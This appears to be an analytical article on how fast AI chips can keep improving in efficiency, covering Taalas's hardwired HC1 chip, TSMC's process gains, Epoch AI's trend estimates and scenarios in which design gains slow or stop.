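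Matrix multiplication is the part of AI most like mining, because nearly every network uses it, it has changed little, and designers have already built most of the obvious circuits for it. When a model answers a question, its memory use is more like that of video decoding, where the off-chip memory can use more energy than the decoder. AI developers can also change the task itself, as game developers can. In the discussion after his lecture, Dally agreed that researchers tend to create algorithms that run well on existing GPUs. So researchers also fit the task to the chip, which miners cannot do.

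### Building the weights into the chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, eliminates most of the data movement by building a model's weights into the circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas lists it as an 815-square-millimetre, 6 nm chip with 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven per weight. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so storing 8 billion 4-bit weights in it would take about 192 billion transistors.

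The HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. With 4-bit weights, a conventional chip would have to read about 4 gigabytes for each token, so matching that speed would require reading 68,000 gigabytes per second, more than nine times the memory speed of TPU v7. The HC1 avoids this limit because its weights never move.

Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the announcement by Taalas's chief executive, says the HC1 is nearly 10 times as fast as the best alternative, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. The sources of the speed measurements vary:

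| Hardware running Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company |
| Groq | about 600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Taalas |

The speeds for Cerebras and Groq, two other makers of AI chips, come from The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. The H200 figure follows from Taalas's claim of a 73-fold advantage, reported in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that an outside writer who tried the public demonstration saw 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on ordinary questions. This was not a controlled test, because the speeds were those reported by the demonstration itself, but the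 result makes the claimed speed credible.

The HC1's 73-fold advantage is in speed for one user, not in total work done. GPUs perform worst on this measure because they normally serve many users each time they read the weights. A fair test of efficiency would compare total tokens per joule at the same answer quality. Taalas reports that a server uses 2.5 kilowatts but doesn't report its total output, so its tokens per joule remain unknown. Because the HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, its answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's, as Bajic acknowledges. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in its second design, the HC2.

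### What happens when the model changes?

A finished HC1 can only run Llama 3.1 8B, so a different model needs a new chip. To make this cheaper, Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each model, and it says it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. It has yet to show that speed with a leading model. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, points out that the model in the February 2026 demonstration dated from July 2024. Part of that delay came from designing the first chip, which won't have to be repeated for later models.

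Owners can adjust the built-in model slightly with low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to each large matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the correction can be the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix. Together these have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. Adapters can change the model's style or teach it a narrow task, but they can't make an old model match a newer, much more capable one.

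Model size is another constraint. The HC2 targets models with about 20 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. If the operator replaced the model, all of them would become useless, whereas GPUs could load the new weights.

Designing a chip for one type of model, while keeping the weights in memory, is less risky but still limits what the chip can run. Dally's example is DeepSeek V3, a language model that used a new form of attention and a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token. A chip hard-wired for the older attention method couldn't have adapted to the new one. He argues that such a restriction gains almost nothing, because a programmable chip with matrix instructions is nearly as efficient.

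Large chip companies still see a use for these designs. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. Such a system could keep a stable, popular model on fixed chips and run new or rarely used models on GPUs. It is still unclear how many models stay popular long enough to justify their own chips.

### Is AI nearing the miners' position?

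The best evidence that gains from specialization are running out for AI chips comes from Dally's figures. Instruction overhead has fallen from 95% to 11%, and the numbers the chips calculate with have shrunk from 32 bits to 4. Shorter numbers, more silicon and better manufacturing explain almost all of the gain from the H100 to Blackwell. Dally said that "some of the easy things have been mined", although he expects several more doublings. If developers settled on one kind of model and stopped changing it, designers would eventually remove the remaining memory overhead too. Taalas's chip already removes the largest part of that overhead for a small model, but its successors could not remove the same data movement again.

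But Bitcoin miners could never change the calculation their chips perform. AI developers can replace a demanding operation with a less demanding one, as DeepSeek did with attention, and chip designers can then build circuits for the new operation. When a new bottleneck appears, they can try to remove that too.

More efficient models don't always mean better chips, however. A network that needs a tenth of the operations usually runs faster on old hardware too, just as newer upscaling software improved games on older graphics cards. Such a network counts as progress in chip design only if new chips gain more from it than old ones. Frequent changes to models create new savings for chip designers, but they also discourage the deepest specialization, because a chip with a model's weights permanently built in may become outdated before it has paid for itself.

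For matrix multiplication alone, AI chips probably resemble Bitcoin mining chips more closely, since little overhead remains and the numbers already use few bits. For complete AI systems, graphics chips are the better comparison. Frame rates in ordinary games rose mostly because transistors improved. New tasks such as ray tracing sped up greatly when Nvidia first built circuits for them, but the gains were much smaller a few generations later.

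## How fast would AI chips improve if their specialization gains ran out?

Without further gains from specialization, AI chips would do about 13% more work per joule each year. They have been improving by 26% to 40% a year, depending mainly on whether the switch to shorter number formats is counted. Over ten years, 13% a year compounds to a 3.4-fold gain, while the recent pace would compound to a 10- to 29-fold gain.

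### The process rate

The 13% is the process rate, the yearly gain a company would get by moving the same design to each new node. It depends on how much less power the new node needs at the same speed, and on how many years pass between nodes:

process rate = (1 ÷ (1 − power reduction))^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Suppose a new node arrives every three years and cuts the power needed for the same work by 30%. The chip then does 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much work per joule. Over three years, that is a gain of about 13% a year, since the cube root of 1.43 is 1.126.

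TSMC's figures are close to this example. TSMC (2025) announced that A14 would use up to 30% less power than N2, its first 2 nm process, at the same speed. A later company slide put the reduction at 27% and also compared A14 with the 7 nm process of 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*.

| Comparison | Gain in work per joule | Years | Process rate |
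|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14, first announcement | up to 1.43 times | 3 | up to 13% |
| N2 to A14, later slide | 1.37 times | 3 | 11% |
| 7 nm to A14 | 4.2 times | 10 | 15% |

The ten-year figure is higher because nodes used to arrive faster. TSMC's 7, 5 and 3 nm processes came two years apart, while the two latest steps take about three years each. The power reduction per node has stayed near 30%.

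These figures come from a seller, so the true rate of improvement could be lower. If a new node every three years cut power by only 20%, the rate would be about 8% a year.

Gains from manufacturing are also hard to separate from gains from design. TSMC's promised power saving for A14 over N2P works out to 1.3 times as much work per joule, but the company claims 1.5 times in a separate comparison, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P*. The higher figure assumes that designers use fast circuits only where timing is critical and low-power circuits everywhere else. TSMC supplies both kinds of circuit, but the gain depends on how well the chip's designers use them.

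### The measured trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, has published several estimates of how fast AI chips improve. Comparing chips at the same number format excludes the gain from switching to numbers with fewer bits. Designers can hardly repeat that gain now that chips calculate with 4 bits.

| Measure | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Work per joule, 32-bit numbers throughout | 2010 to 2023 | 26% |
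| Work per joule, leading chips | Up to 2024 | 40% |
| Work per joule, Nvidia's A100 to B200 | 2020 to 2024 | 32% |
| Work per dollar, 32-bit numbers throughout | 2010 to 2023 | 39% |
| Work per dollar, adjusted for number length | 2023 to 2025 | 49% |

The first figure comes from an Epoch AI study of chips used in notable AI experiments. It leaves out the matrix units, which work with shorter numbers, so it understates how much the chips improved at AI. The 40% figure, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), probably overstates future gains. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* repeats it but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or only 29% a year. The same page says the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, or 32% a year.

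To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It calculated performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the length of its numbers in bits, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers shows no gain.

The 49% annual rate has a wide margin of error (36% to 66%) and covers three years of uneven growth. Work per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year. But that longer period includes a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units.

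### If design gains halve or stop

The scenarios below treat all improvement above the process rate as a gain from design. At the 40% trend, the design gain is 1.40 ÷ 1.13 = 1.24, or 24% a year. Halving the design gain to 12% gives a total improvement of 1.13 × 1.12 = 1.27, or 27% a year.

The rate at which new manufacturing processes lower the cost of computation has to be estimated differently, from circuit density and speed. TSMC promises that A14 will fit about 20% more circuits into the same area than N2 and run them up to 15% faster. Together, these gains would allow up to 1.38 times as much work per square millimetre after three years, or 11% more a year. New nodes usually cost more per square millimetre, so 11% is a generous estimate of the yearly gain in work per dollar.

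| Scenario | Yearly gain | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work per joule** | | | |
| 40% trend continues | 40% | 5.4 times | 29 times |
| Its design gains halve | 27% | 3.2 times | 11 times |
| 26% trend continues | 26% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Its design gains halve | 20% | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Design gains stop | 13% | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| **Work per dollar** | | | |
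| 49% trend continues | 49% | 7.3 times | 54 times |
| Its design gains halve | 30% | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| Design gains stop | 11% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

If design gains stopped, chips would be 1.7 to 2.9 times less energy-efficient after five years than if the trend had continued, and 3 to 8.5 times less after ten.

Part of this gap would appear even if design kept improving at its past pace, because manufacturing gains have slowed. The estimates used earlier for mining chips imply a 9.2-fold gain from transistors between 40 nm and 5 nm. Nvidia's chips took about 12 years to make that transition, so manufacturing contributed about 20% a year. Design would have added 5% a year to reach the 26% trend, or 17% to reach the 40% trend. The same design gains, combined with today's 13% a year from manufacturing, would improve chips by 19% to 32% a year, or 6- to 16-fold over ten years.

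Prices depend on profit margins as well as technology. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But Google buys its chips at close to manufacturing cost, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to charge less, performance per dollar would rise even if the chips didn't improve, but only until the margin was gone.

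### How much can designers still add?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff would expect AI chips to end up near the bottom of that table. If TSMC also stopped introducing better processes, even the 13% would fall to zero. This won't happen soon, since TSMC (2026) plans two improved versions of A14 for 2029.

The record of Bitcoin mining chips suggests that it is too pessimistic to assume design gains would stop completely. Mining chips gained 4% to 10% a year from design after 2016, even though the calculation they perform is fixed. Combined with 13% a year from process improvements, the same design gains would improve AI chips by 18% to 24% a year, which is closer to the scenarios where design gains halve.

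Dally and colleagues see more room for gains from specialization. In 2020 they described specialized chips as one of the few ways left to keep improving computers. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer architecture, made a similar case in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019). Both groups were mainly thinking of the many tasks that still ran on general-purpose processors.

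Dally's team wrote a program for comparing DNA sequences on a GPU in one day, and it was 25 times as energy-efficient as a CPU version. An FPGA version took two months and was 4 times as efficient as the GPU. An ASIC was 16 times as efficient as the FPGA, and therefore 64 times as efficient as the GPU, but adding one special instruction to the GPU would let it match the ASIC. A GPU maker can therefore still make a gain this large on a calculation that its chips have no circuits for. Nvidia's chips already have most of that gain for matrix multiplication, so large future gains depend on AI developers adopting new calculations or on improvements outside the arithmetic circuits.

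Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, each unit of arithmetic became about 1.8 times as useful for agents that year, a gain that a comparison of peak speeds would miss.

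AMD is more optimistic than any of the scenarios. It projects that its systems will do 20 times as much computation per watt in 2030 as in 2024, according to DataCenterNews, which is a gain of 65% a year. If manufacturing improved efficiency by 13% a year, it would contribute a factor of about 2, and the other factor of 10 would have to come from chip design, memory, networking and number formats. The projection covers whole racks and uses expected figures for future products, so it is weak evidence that such gains are possible.

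Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth looked at the economics of specialization in a 2021 paper. A dedicated chip has to earn back its design cost before general-purpose chips catch up, so it becomes more attractive when those chips improve slowly. Andrews, in *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, a set of lecture slides, gives their estimates of how many chips a buyer must need before a dedicated design pays off:

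| Yearly improvement of CPUs | Dedicated chip 100 times as fast | Dedicated chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
| 8% | 15,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The same logic applies to narrower AI chips. If GPUs improve by 40% a year, they overtake a chip with a twofold advantage in about two years, but at 13% a year they need almost six. A slowdown in GPUs would therefore make it more worthwhile to build chips for one kind of model, like those of Taalas, which would bring some further gains from specialization. The market is large enough for such chips, since the five biggest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. However, Thompson and Spanuth warn that specialization leaves some users behind. A developer whose model didn't suit the popular chips would have to use general ones that were barely improving.

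### Better software and algorithms

Software can also make up for slower chips. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT rewrote a simple Python program that multiplied two large matrices. The final version ran more than 60,000 times as fast on the same computer. Large AI companies already use carefully tuned code for this calculation, so they can't expect a gain nearly that large.

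They have gained more from better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer has fallen 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on a harder one. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall at a given level of performance range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

Even the lowest of these figures is well above the 1.49-fold yearly gain in hardware. Dividing 3.2 by 1.49 leaves a gain of about 2-fold a year from better models, better software and lower profit margins. If hardware improved by only 11% a year and the other gains continued, the cost of a correct answer would still fall about 2.4-fold a year. But these estimates cover short periods and particular tests, and they measure the falling cost of existing abilities rather than progress at the frontier.

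### Why total computing power could keep growing

If chips improved more slowly, the growth of total computing power wouldn't slow by the same amount, because companies can also buy more chips. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips.

Efficiency accounts for part of the growth of the largest data centres. Their record computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that their record power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt grows about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for individual chips.

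If efficiency improved by only 13% a year and power kept growing at its current pace, computing capacity would grow 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months instead of every seven. After three years, the largest data centre would have half the computing capacity it would have on the current trend. To avoid any slowdown, its owner would have to increase power 2.9-fold a year.

Slower gains in work per dollar would make it much more expensive to keep adding computing power at the current rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If work per dollar rises by 49% a year, spending has to grow 1.7-fold a year to maintain that growth. If work per dollar rose by only 11% a year, spending would have to grow 2.25-fold. The sales in Epoch's price data add up to about $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Three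 years later, buyers would need to spend about $280 billion a quarter at the 49% rate and nearly $690 billion at the 11% rate.

Neither spending nor power use can grow this fast for long. At the current pace, the power of the largest data centre would rise 64-fold in five years. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so eliminating all the power used for cooling, networking and other equipment would yield a gain of 2.5-fold at most, and only once. When an operator can't get more power, its computing capacity grows only as fast as efficiency improves, whether that is 13% or 40% a year.

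### Forecasts that include a hardware limit

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI forecast that GPUs of the current type would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second. They assumed that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. The fastest chip in Epoch's data up to 2023 already reached about 90 trillion, close to the lower limit. At the historical pace of doubling every 2.3 years, chips would reach the upper limit around 2031. The forecast covers only 32-bit operations on a single chip, so it does not rule out gains from shorter numbers or from using more chips.

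By contrast, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that current trends will continue through 2030. The computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, so each dollar has bought about 43% more computation every year. If that gain fell to 11%, the same growth in spending would increase training computation 3.9-fold a year. After four years, the largest training runs would use a little over a third of the computation that the current trend implies.
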